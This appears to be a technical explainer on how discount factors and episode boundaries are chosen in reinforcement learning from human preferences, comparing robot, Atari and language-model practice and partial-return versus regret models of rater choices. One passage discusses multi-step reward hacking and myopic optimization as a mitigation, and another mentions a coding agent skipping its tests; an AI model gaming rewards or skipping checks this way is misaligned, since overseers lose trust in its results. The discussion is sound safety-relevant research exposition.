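# Discount factors and episode structure in reinforcement learning from human preferences

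## Returns, episodes and pairwise comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human preferences, a person picks the better of two examples of behaviour, such as two clips of a simulated robot or two answers from a chatbot. An algorithm fits a numerical score to many such choices, and training then pushes a program towards behaviour that scores well. Early work used video games and robot simulations, and these methods are now routinely used to train language models.

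Defining a task from pairwise comparisons also requires choosing a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and an episode, which sets where rewards start and stop counting. Much of the theory assumes a discount factor below 1, while language-model training mostly uses exactly 1, and a result that holds under one choice may not hold under the other.

### States, rewards and the discount factor

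The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. It also has a reward function r, which attaches a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The return from step t is the discounted sum of the rewards from there on:

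Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γ Gₜ₊₁

The goal of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with a high expected return. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when γ is 1, the task is undiscounted.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount keeps the return finite when a task never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The discount can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. The expected lifetime is then 1/(1−γ) steps, which is called the effective horizon. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the effective horizon has the same role in performance bounds for tasks without an end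 as the fixed length has in bounds for fixed-length tasks.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | 500 steps away | 2,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.003% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 1 | unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The cut-off is gradual, since a reward exactly one effective horizon away still keeps a little over a third of its weight. But the small difference between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 determines whether an event 500 steps ahead has any practical influence. A language model produces one short piece of text (a token) per step, so 500 steps is an answer of a few hundred words.

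### Where an episode ends

An episode is one run of a task from a start state to the point where rewards stop counting. In a finite-horizon task, every episode has the same length. In an episodic task, an episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, so lengths can differ. A continuing task never ends, so it needs either γ < 1 or a different objective, such as the average reward per step. Some authors also call finite-horizon tasks "episodic".

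When episodes have a fixed, finite length, γ = 1 works because the sum of rewards is finite. It can also work when lengths vary, but then we have to assume the sum is finite. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) aim to maximize the undiscounted total reward and explicitly assume that it is finite for every policy.

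*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software library for reinforcement learning tasks, distinguishes two ways episodes end in practice, termination and truncation. Termination happens when the task reaches a state after which no reward can follow, such as when a robot has fallen or a game is won. Mathematically, this is equivalent to entering an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward. Truncation happens when a time limit stops a task that could have continued.

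The distinction between termination and truncation matters when an algorithm estimates future reward. The future value is 0 after a termination, but after a truncation the algorithm should use its own estimate of the value that would have followed, which is called bootstrapping. Older code often used a single "done" flag for both cases and so used 0 after truncations too. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* marks that formula as incorrect. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a set number of laps. If the finish is treated as a termination, a car isn't penalised if it would crash just past the line, whereas treating the finish as a truncation makes training favour driving that could continue.

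In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot in episodes of only 200 steps, bootstrapping at each cutoff, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. When the time limit is part of the task, they instead recommend treating it as a termination and adding the remaining time to the state, because otherwise two situations with very different futures look identical.

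### Value functions and the reference policy

The value function V(s) is the expected return when following a policy from state s. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return when taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse action a is than the policy's average behaviour in s.

Training on human feedback generally adds one more ingredient. It starts from an existing model, the reference policy π_ref, and penalises movement away from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref), times a coefficient β. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, work out what happens to the value functions when each step's reward becomes rₜ − β KLₜ. The discount then multiplies the penalty as well as the reward. Their Q-function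 leaves out the penalty for the first step, because the first action is already given. For the best policy under this objective, three relations hold:

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

Q(s,a) = E[r(s,a) + γ V(s′)], with V(s′) = 0 if s′ is terminal

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

The middle line is the soft Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to its immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state s′. It is called "soft" because the first line uses a smoothed maximum over actions instead of the plain maximum. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. With β = 1, the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time and V is 0.62. With β = 0.1, it almost always takes that action and V rises to 0.93. As β goes to zero, V approaches the larger Q-value and the equation becomes the ordinary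 Bellman equation.

Taking logarithms in the third line gives β log(π/π_ref) = Q − V, so the policy and its reference determine the soft advantages. This is why some methods can learn from comparisons without fitting a separate reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, instead include the term β log π_ref(a|s) in Q, which changes the formulas but not the policy.

Discounting also helps solve the Bellman equation. One can start from any guess and apply the equation's right-hand side repeatedly. If γ < 1 and rewards are bounded, each pass multiplies the error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a unique solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this contraction property among the mathematical advantages of discounting. The argument fails at γ = 1, but for text, *Spectral Souping* (2026) gets a unique solution from the fact that generation stops at a final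 step, from which one can compute the values backwards.

### From comparisons to a reward

All of this presupposes a reward function, and in preference learning there is none to begin with. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern for getting one. They showed people pairs of segments, clips of behaviour one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The model behind the fit is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option depends on the difference between two scores. The score here is the partial return R(σ), the sum of the unknown rewards inside segment σ:

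P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(σ₂) − R(σ₁)))

Two segments with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. To fit the reward, a neural network is trained to minimize the sum of −log P over the choices people made, which makes those choices as probable as possible. If the network gives σ₁ a lead of 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31 when the person chose σ₁ and 1.31 when the person chose σ₂. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a choice for each segment and dropped pairs that the person could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

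Partial return is one candidate for the score. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue instead for regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour.

The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward. In the 2017 experiments, the two stages ran at the same time. The policy produced new behaviour, people compared clips of it, and their answers continually updated the reward network. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. For language models, the stages usually run one after the other. The basic order in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is to train a model that can follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to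 them, then optimise the language model against it.

### Two descriptions of text generation

A language model's answer fits the framework in two ways, and the literature moves between them, often within a single paper.

| | Token-level decision process | Contextual bandit |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | The whole response |
| Transition | Append the token | None |
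| Length of an episode | One step per token | One step |
| Reward | Penalty at every token, score on the last | One score, minus a penalty |
| Effect of γ | Shrinks rewards that lie further ahead | None |

In the token-level description, transitions are deterministic, and the state determines the time step because it contains all the text so far. The episode ends at a special end token or at a length limit. *ShiQ* (2025), which trains language models with a Bellman equation, sets the discount γ to 0 in both cases. This treats reaching the length limit as a termination, although a response cut off mid-sentence looks more like a truncation.

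At γ = 1, the two descriptions give a response the same return. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the token penalties add up to the penalty on the whole response, and the score is not discounted. When γ is below 1, the returns differ. With γ = 0.99 and a score of 1 on the last token, ignoring the penalty, the return from the first token is 0.37 for a 100-token answer and 0.14 for a 200-token answer, even though the reward model rated them equally. In the bandit description, both answers have a return of 1.

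Developers usually fit the reward as if for a bandit, with one score per response, and then learn values and optimise token by token. Rafailov and colleagues see this as a contradiction, while Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, treats both the bandit and token-level descriptions as legitimate and sorts algorithms by which one they use. The contradiction does little harm when γ is 1 but becomes a real mismatch when γ is lower.

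### The four places where a discount can enter

Papers tend to write a single γ. In preference learning the symbol can stand for four different things.

A discount factor can describe the rater. A person comparing two clips may care more about how a clip begins than how it ends, or the reverse, or may weigh both equally. Nobody can observe this discounting directly. Knox and colleagues point to research in psychology and economics showing that people do not typically discount exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, is one popular alternative, so there may be no single γ that describes the rater.

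The preference model has its own discount, which weights the rewards in each segment's partial return when the model is fitted to the rater's choices. Christiano and colleagues used none. They noted that this could amount to modelling a person who is indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that an explicit discount, or one inferred from the person's choices, would also be reasonable. Knox and colleagues suspect that learning works best when the fitted discount matches the rater's, but call their guidance speculative because the question lacks a rigorous study. They also show that a partial-return fit cannot always recover the rater's discount. When each segment is a single step, as when a whole response is treated as one action, its one reward has weight γ⁰ = 1 whatever γ is, so the comparisons carry no information about the discount.

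γ is also part of the policy's objective, so changing it can change the best policy even when the reward stays the same. When the choice is between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after a hundred steps, the best policy takes the 1 at γ = 0.99, where the later reward is worth 0.73, and waits at γ = 0.999, where it is worth 1.81.

The last is the advantage estimator, which turns sampled rewards into a training signal for each action. Here, γ can be set below 1 purely to reduce noise. In their 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues keep the objective undiscounted and use γ only in the estimator, so its value does not describe the goal. It makes the estimator largely ignore effects that arrive much later than 1/(1−γ) steps after an action, and this introduces bias even when the value function is perfectly accurate. On a simulated walking robot, with episodes of up to 2,000 steps, they got their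 best results with γ between 0.99 and 0.995, an effective horizon of 100 to 200 steps.

The four values can differ within one project without anyone intending it. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward with no discount, then trained the policy with algorithm settings that had worked on traditional reinforcement learning tasks. They adjusted only the setting that governs exploration, so they kept the discount used for those tasks.

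## Deciding what counts as one episode, and which discount published methods use

Published methods tested on simulated robots and video games mostly train the policy with a discount factor of 0.99 or slightly more. Methods for language models nearly always use a discount factor of 1, with an episode that starts with a prompt and stops at the end of one response.

The episode has to come first, because a discount means little until we know which steps it covers.

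### Robots and video games

In control tasks, people compare clips that are much shorter than the runs the policy trains on. Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips lasting 1.5 seconds for robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot) and about 1.7 seconds for Atari games (25 steps). They trained the robot policies at γ = 0.995 and the Atari policies at γ = 0.99, which give effective horizons of 200 and 100 steps. The Atari horizon was therefore about four times as long as the clips raters compared.

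Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length to save rating time. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, while with longer clips the rating time grew roughly in line with the length. They used the shortest clips for which the time grew this way. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. When they cut the robot segments to a single step, they would have needed many more comparisons for the same result.

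The instructions also told raters to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. If an Atari clip began after the player had died, raters could treat it as average play. A rater who follows these instructions gives no weight to anything after the clip, but the policy is trained to maximize reward over a longer horizon. This is possible because the reward network learns a reward for each step, and training can add up those rewards over any number of steps.

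The mismatch between the undiscounted preference model and the discounted policy training is moderate within a clip. At γ = 0.99, the last of 25 steps would count 79% as much as the first, and in the longest robot clips, at γ = 0.995, it would count 74% as much. The mismatch is large over a whole run, because a reward 500 steps away keeps only 8% of its weight at γ = 0.995. Christiano and colleagues describe the policy's aim as maximising the sum of predicted rewards, with no discount, so 0.995 and 0.99 are best read as settings of the training algorithms.

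The Atari games were reset as usual, but the resets were hidden from the agent. This turned all of training into a single continuing task, so γ = 1 was hardly feasible.

Two later methods for control tasks don't use a separate reward model. Inverse preference learning (IPL) fits a Q-function to the comparisons, and its theory requires a discount γ below 1. The IPL paper's settings tables don't list γ, so anyone reproducing the results has to find it in the code.

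Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Its theory also includes a discount, but its experiments set γ = 1. Two of the baselines, P-IQL and proximal policy optimization (PPO), used 0.99. P-IQL fits a reward first and then learns a Q-function from it. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Part of any gap between CPL and these baselines could therefore come from the discount. The comparison may still be fair, because 0.99 may suit the baselines better. Running each method at both values would separate the effect of the discount from the effect of the method.

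### Language models

The use of γ = 1 for text goes back to OpenAI's first experiments with human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) counted one prompt with its continuation as an episode and trained on two million episodes. They set γ = 1 but left many of PPO's other settings at their defaults. In the writing-style tasks, each continuation was 24 tokens long. Raters picked the best of four continuations, so the loss extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to four.

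Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to having raters compare two outputs at a time, in this case summaries of a Reddit post. The target length was under 48 tokens. According to a footnote, the episode ends when the policy produces the end token, and γ = 1. The reward model scores only whole summaries.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The paper calls the environment a bandit, but the training also subtracts a penalty at every token and uses a learned value function, both of which belong to the token-level description. They state in an appendix that they applied no discount when estimating advantages.

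In that paper, γ is the weight on an extra training term that keeps the model close to its original training text, not a discount factor. It is 27.8 for the main models and 0 for a simpler variant.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarisation experiment from scratch in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They list γ = 1.0, and λ = 0.95 for the advantage estimator. They also trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a reinforcement learning stage. The DPO loss has no discount because it compares the log-probabilities of two whole responses, weighting every token equally.

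More recent practice has kept the convention. In *Lecture 3*, Lambert describes an episode for a language model as one prompt and its completion, with γ typically 1. The reason, according to his textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, is that training optimises the completion as a whole rather than its individual tokens. The chapter also covers two newer algorithms, REINFORCE Leave One Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Both sample several completions of the same prompt, compare their scores, and give every token in a completion the same advantage, so discounting between tokens does not apply.

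| Method | Episode | What is compared | Discount in the theory | Discount in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | A run with no early ending | Two clips of 15–60 steps | None in the preference model | 0.995 for the policy |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | One continuous run | Two clips of 25 steps | None in the preference model | 0.99 for the policy |
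| IPL | A run of a control task | Two segments | Below 1 | Not in the paper's tables |
| CPL | A run of a control task | Two segments | Discounted | 1 (P-IQL and PPO baselines: 0.99) |
| Ziegler and colleagues | One prompt and continuation | Four continuations | None | 1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | One post and summary | Two summaries | None | 1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | One prompt and response | Rankings of 4–9 responses | None | 1 |
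| Huang and colleagues, PPO | One post and summary | Two summaries | None | 1 |
| DPO | One prompt and response | Two responses | None in the loss | No setting to choose |
| RLOO and GRPO, as Lambert's chapter describes them | One prompt and completion | Scores of several completions | Between 0 and 1 | Typically 1 |

In Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, *Definitions & Background* defines the discount as 0 ≤ γ < 1. This excludes γ = 1, the value the book reports as standard, although its chapter on reinforcement learning allows it. The narrower definition suits tasks without an end. Reviewers may find papers that similarly copy their preliminaries from general reinforcement learning and then run experiments that those definitions don't cover.

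### What a lower discount does to text

Some work on text uses a discount below 1. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023) trains models with PPO to stop reproducing memorised text and sets γ = 0.95 at the token level. The stated reason is that discounting improves stability by reducing the reward that reaches the first tokens.

How much discounting reduces the final reward for the first token depends on the length of the response. At γ = 0.95, the first token receives 31% of the final score in a 24-token response and 9% in a 48-token one. At γ = 0.99, the usual setting in control tasks, the figures are 79% and 62%, so Ziegler and Stiennon's tasks would probably still have worked. InstructGPT would not have, because its responses could run to 1,000 tokens, and the first token of the longest ones would have received 0.004% of the score.

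The penalty for leaving the reference policy makes this worse, since it arrives at every token and not only at the end. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) writes out the Q-function for this case:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[γ^(T−1−t) R − c Σ γ^(t′−t) KLₜ′]

Here R is the score of the finished text, T is its length, c is the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs from the present token to the last. Discounting shrinks the score more the further the present token is from the end, but it hardly shrinks the nearest penalties.

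If a 200-token response receives a score of 1 at the end and a penalty of 0.001 at every token, the first token's return at γ = 1 includes the full score and penalties totaling 0.2. At γ = 0.95, the score contributes only about 0.00004 and the penalties about 0.02, which is about 500 times as much. Training would then do little to the opening of the response except keep it close to the reference policy.

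The same paper calls the choice of γ a trade-off, because a high discount factor also causes problems. When the distant future counts fully, random variation late in a text changes the value of early tokens, which makes the Q-function hard to learn. Huang and colleagues' results show that γ = 1 is workable at short lengths. With summaries of at most 53 tokens, the language model they used as a judge preferred their best model's output to the human-written reference nearly 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence for responses of several thousand tokens, which have far more variation to average out.

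### Whether a horizon means anything with one final reward

A forum discussion of Stiennon and colleagues' paper, under nostalgebraist's post *on learning to summarize*, includes an argument that the discount isn't a real choice for text.

A commenter described the horizon as a setting that controls how many steps a reward can be traced back over. It equals the length of the text in the summarisation work, and would be 1 in an alternative that nostalgebraist had proposed. nostalgebraist replied, and the commenter agreed, that neither a horizon nor a discount makes sense as a setting when the only reward comes at the end, as it does in both the summarisation work and the Go program AlphaGo. If the horizon is n steps shorter than the episode, the value function is 0 for the first n steps. With a horizon of 1, the policy would stay identical to the starting model until the last token, which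 would get all the credit. The setting becomes meaningful when there are rewards along the way, as in Atari games.

The argument is right for the case nostalgebraist describes, where all episodes have the same length and receive one reward at the end. A gradual discount does even less damage there than a hard cut-off, because it multiplies the return of every action at a given step by the same number. The best action remains the best, and only the strength of the learning signal changes.

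Actual training departs from that case in two ways. The penalty is applied at every token, so a discount changes the balance between score and penalty, as in the 200-token example. Lengths also vary, because Stiennon and colleagues end the episode at the end token. At γ = 0.99, a 24-token summary with a score of 0.85 would have a return of 0.67 from its first token, higher than the 0.62 for a better, 48-token summary with a score of 1. Stiennon and colleagues also shift the scores so that the human-written summaries average 0, which gives poor summaries negative scores. A discount would bring those negative scores closer to 0 the longer the summaries ran.

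According to Lambert's chapter, many developers now switch the penalty off when they train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. This leaves a single reward at the end, which is closer to the forum's case. But answer lengths vary widely, so a discount could still change which answer has the higher return.

### Token, response or conversation

An episode can be shorter or longer than one response. nostalgebraist suggested making it a single token. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", the error is the last word, and a person could mark that word instead of rejecting the whole text. Training would then lower the probability of that token in that context, without having to infer which token was wrong from a score for the whole text.

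This works when a mistake is in one place. It is less suited to a summary that leaves out the main point, where no single token is wrong. nostalgebraist accepts that scoring whole texts makes the most sense if people can't judge quality token by token.

An ordinary reward model does not provide valid scores for individual tokens. Huang and colleagues found that the values their reward models produced before the end token of a summary were almost always negative. Training had used only the value at the end token, so the earlier values were not valid scores. An episode of one response therefore fits the usual data best, because raters compared whole responses.

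Chatbots, however, hold conversations. Let Rₖ be the score of the response in turn k, and let Γ be a discount between turns, separate from the discount γ between tokens. The return from turn k is then:

Rₖ + Γ Rₖ₊₁ + Γ² Rₖ₊₂ + …

In single-response training, the model is given the conversation so far as the prompt and samples one response, and the episode ends once that response is scored. The update for turn k includes Rₖ but no later scores, which corresponds to Γ = 0 in the formula. Within the response γ is still 1, so each token gets full credit for rewards up to the end of its own response and none for rewards after it.

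Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. If the model asks a clarifying question, that turn scores 0.2 and its answer in the next turn scores 1. If it guesses, the guess scores 0.5 and the follow-up scores 0.4. Asking is better when Γ = 1 (1.2 to 0.9), guessing is better when Γ = 0 (0.5 to 0.2), and the two are equal at Γ = 0.5.

Single-response training thus treats the end of each response as a termination, like the finish line in the car race, although the user may well reply. Adding longer conversations to the prompts doesn't change this. The model practices answering in the fifth turn, but its first response still gets no credit or blame for how the fifth turn goes.

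Raters may partly make up for this. If a rater prefers a clarifying question because they expect it to lead to a better answer, their score already reflects a forecast of the next turn, even though the optimisation uses a discount of 0 between turns.

There is a safety argument for keeping that combination on purpose. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about the paper *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. When it takes several steps, the early steps lead to reward only later, so training that ignores later rewards does not reinforce them. Whoever approves each step has to supply the foresight. A discount of 0 between turns is therefore not always a mistake, but it relies more on the raters' judgement.

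A developer who wants later turns to count has to score them and count those scores toward the earlier responses. This requires conversations in which the next user message depends on what the model has just written, so a fixed set of prompts isn't enough. If the episode covers the whole conversation but the discount factor γ stays at 0.99 per token, a score that arrives 300 tokens later keeps only 5% of its weight, and the training remains close to single-response training.

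### Reasoning models and agents

Episodes are longer for models that reason at length or use tools, but each is still one answer to one prompt. Lambert's chapter describes problems that take from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, and answers that include tool calls. The task now sets the boundary of the episode, and the score at the end applies to everything the model wrote while working on it.

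Ending an episode at a user's message but not at a tool's output treats similar events very differently. Suppose a model writes a program and the program fails. If a tool returns the error message, the episode continues with a discount of 1 across the message, and the first attempt shares in the credit for the eventual fix. If a user pastes the same message into a chat, single-response training has already ended the episode, so the discount across the message is 0 and the first attempt gets no credit for the fix.

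Tools also change the decision process, because the next state then depends on the tool's output as well as the model's own tokens. That output is part of the state but not part of the model's actions.

In a long episode, one score gives little information about any particular step. The glossary entry *Credit Assignment* gives the example of an agent that works for an hour, takes hundreds of steps reading, searching and editing files, and produces a disappointing result. RLOO and GRPO give every token of such a run the same advantage, including tokens in the steps that were fine. Lowering the discount factor γ would favour late steps over early ones regardless of which were at fault, so it would not help to find the bad step. In a run of 100,000 tokens, γ would have to be about 0.999993 for the first token to keep even half of the final score.

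If a paper doesn't make the boundary clear, a reader can test the code by changing only the score of a later turn in one recorded conversation or agent run, then recomputing the advantages of the tokens in an earlier turn. If those advantages stay the same, the discount between the two turns is 0, whatever γ is in the settings file. Normalisation has to be off for this test. Huang and colleagues, for example, rescale the advantages by their mean and standard deviation, so changing one turn's score would shift the advantages in other turns even if no reward passes between them.

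## Choosing what a comparison is assumed to measure

The Bradley–Terry model does not specify which scores to compare. Most methods use partial return, and the main alternative is regret. The discount weights events inside the segment in both models, but in the regret model it also determines how far past the end of the segment the rater is assumed to look.

### Partial return and regret

Knox and colleagues define both models with and without a discount.

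| Model | Score of a segment, no discount | Score with a discount |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ rₜ | Σ γᵗ rₜ |
| Regret | −Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] | −Σ γᵗ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] |

Here t is the number of steps from the start of the segment, and V\* and Q\* are the value functions of the optimal policy. The bracketed term is 0 for an optimal action and positive for any other, so a segment's regret is 0 if every action is optimal, and each suboptimal action increases it.

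If the outcome of each action is certain, the values of the states in between cancel. The regret of a segment with L steps is then:

regret(σ) = V\*(s₀) − (r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(L−1) r_(L−1) + γ^L V\*(s_L))

This is the value available at the start, minus what the segment earned and the value still available at its end.

Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One two-step segment heads straight for the goal and another heads directly away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The segment towards the goal has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore gives the segment towards the goal a 98% chance of being preferred.

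With a discount, the two segments still tie in partial return, since both score −(1 + γ). But the regret of the wrong-way segment changes to γ^d (1 + γ)(1 + γ²) if the segment starts d steps from the goal. The table shows the predicted chance that a rater picks the segment that moves towards the goal.

| Distance to the goal | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 98% | 98% | 88% |
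| 50 steps | 98% | 92% | 50% |

At γ = 0.9, a regret model predicts that raters can hardly distinguish moving toward a goal from moving away from it when the goal is 50 steps away. This is implausible if they can see the goal. Anyone using a regret model with a low discount factor should check how far away the decisive events usually are.

Partial return also leaves out anything important that happens just after a clip ends. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the return of the second and the crash comes after the first has ended. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which introduced CPL, uses the discounted regret model for a similar reason.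 When the only reward is for reaching a goal, all segments that stop short of it have the same partial return, even if some were getting closer.

Regret is harder to work with, because the rater has to recognise good behaviour and the algorithm needs the best policy's values for every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a set of policies prepared in advance, for a reward function with only six weights. CPL avoids this calculation by learning the policy directly.

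### When the two models agree

Partial return and regret predict the same choices if transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and end in a terminal state. The value at the end is then 0, and the value at the start cancels when the segments are compared, which leaves only the difference in partial return. This holds with or without a discount.

If the episode ends with the response, two complete responses to the same prompt meet all of these conditions, so a developer who fits a reward model to such pairs does not have to choose between partial return and regret.

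The choice matters again if raters compare unfinished responses or single reasoning steps, because the text still to be written has value. It also matters if they compare responses to different prompts, or if the conversation continues after the responses. Tools and users introduce randomness, which makes the models differ even when the compared segments start and end in the same states.

Knox and colleagues use a small gamble to show the effect of chance. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives 11 or -10 with equal probability. The risky action has an average reward of 0.5, so it is the better decision. The table also includes a third score, the change in expected return, which is the deterministic regret formula applied to the actual outcome, with the sign reversed.

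| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Negated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action, won | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Risky action, lost | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Safe action | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A rater who follows regret sees winning and losing the gamble as equally good, because both result from the same decision. A rater who follows either of the other scores judges the outcome instead. The question of whether to judge the decision or the outcome also arises when a coding agent skips its tests and the program happens to work.

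### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Suppose a rater compared every possible pair of equal-length segments infinitely many times. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if every combination of reward and discount that perfectly fits those comparisons has the same best policies as the rater's own combination.

The regret model is provably identifiable, whether or not the rater's answers are noisy. Only segments made up entirely of optimal actions have a regret of 0, so the most preferred segments reveal the best actions in every state. The algorithm doesn't have to know the rater's discount in advance, but the theorem guarantees only that it recovers the optimal policies, not the discount. With one-step segments, for example, any γ fits equally well if the reward is set equal to the optimal advantage.

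The partial-return model isn't identifiable in general. If the prize in the gamble is 9 instead of 11, the safe action becomes the better one. But a rater who always picks the higher partial return would give the same ranking for either prize, with winning first, the safe action second and losing last, so the rankings can't determine which action is best.

Noise helps in principle, because in the Bradley–Terry model the error rate depends on the size of the lead. But the model predicts about 12 errors in 100,000 answers for a lead of 9 and about 2 for a lead of 11, so no realistic dataset would show the difference. Knox and colleagues also object to relying on human error to take exactly this form.

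The problem doesn't depend on chance. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by one step with reward −10 or by two steps with reward −4 each. The two-step route is better, with a total of −8, but if its steps had reward −6 each, the total would be −12 and the direct step would be better. A noiseless rater who compares single steps always prefers the higher reward, so the rater's answers are the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any fixed segment length.

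The partial return of a one-step segment is the same at every γ, so even unlimited comparisons of such segments can't reveal the discount. In the earlier example of the clarifying question, comparisons of single turns would lead to the same fitted scores whatever the discount between turns, although that discount determines whether asking or guessing is better. If episodes differ in length, adding a constant to every reward can also change the best policy without changing any of these comparisons.

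These results describe what could be learned from raters who follow a preference model exactly. They give a reason to want people to follow the regret model, but they don't show that people do.

### How people chose in a delivery game

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants learned to steer a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants knew the reward function because the instructions listed these amounts. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments.

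The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for low scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep at least once. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers.

| Preference model | Mean loss per answer | Average probability of the actual answer (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

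The regret model predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them well. The size of the gap depends on the choice of pairs, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models disagree.

A more direct test used pairs with the same difference in partial return. Participants still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of about 0.3. This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a segment.

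The researchers also fitted rewards to the answers and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 answers or more, both the partial return and regret models always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. However, these results relied on extra answers that the researchers had collected specifically to improve partial return. With only the first 1,437 answers, partial return always produced policies that were worse than random, while regret always came close to the optimum.

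The game had no discounting or randomness, so the study can't show how people discount future rewards, or whether they judge decisions by their quality or by how they happened to turn out. The participants also knew exactly what everything in the game was worth, unlike people who rate chatbot answers.

### Using an advantage as a reward

Most systems assume that raters choose between segments by partial return, whether or not they do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a system learns if raters choose by regret instead. The system fits a function whose sum over each segment explains the choices, and in this case that function is the optimal advantage A\*. The developer then trains a policy on A\* as if it were a reward.

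If the advantage is exact, the mistake is harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the most an agent can collect from any state is 0. The Q-function of the new task is therefore:

Q(s,a) = A\*(s,a) + γ · 0 = A\*(s,a)

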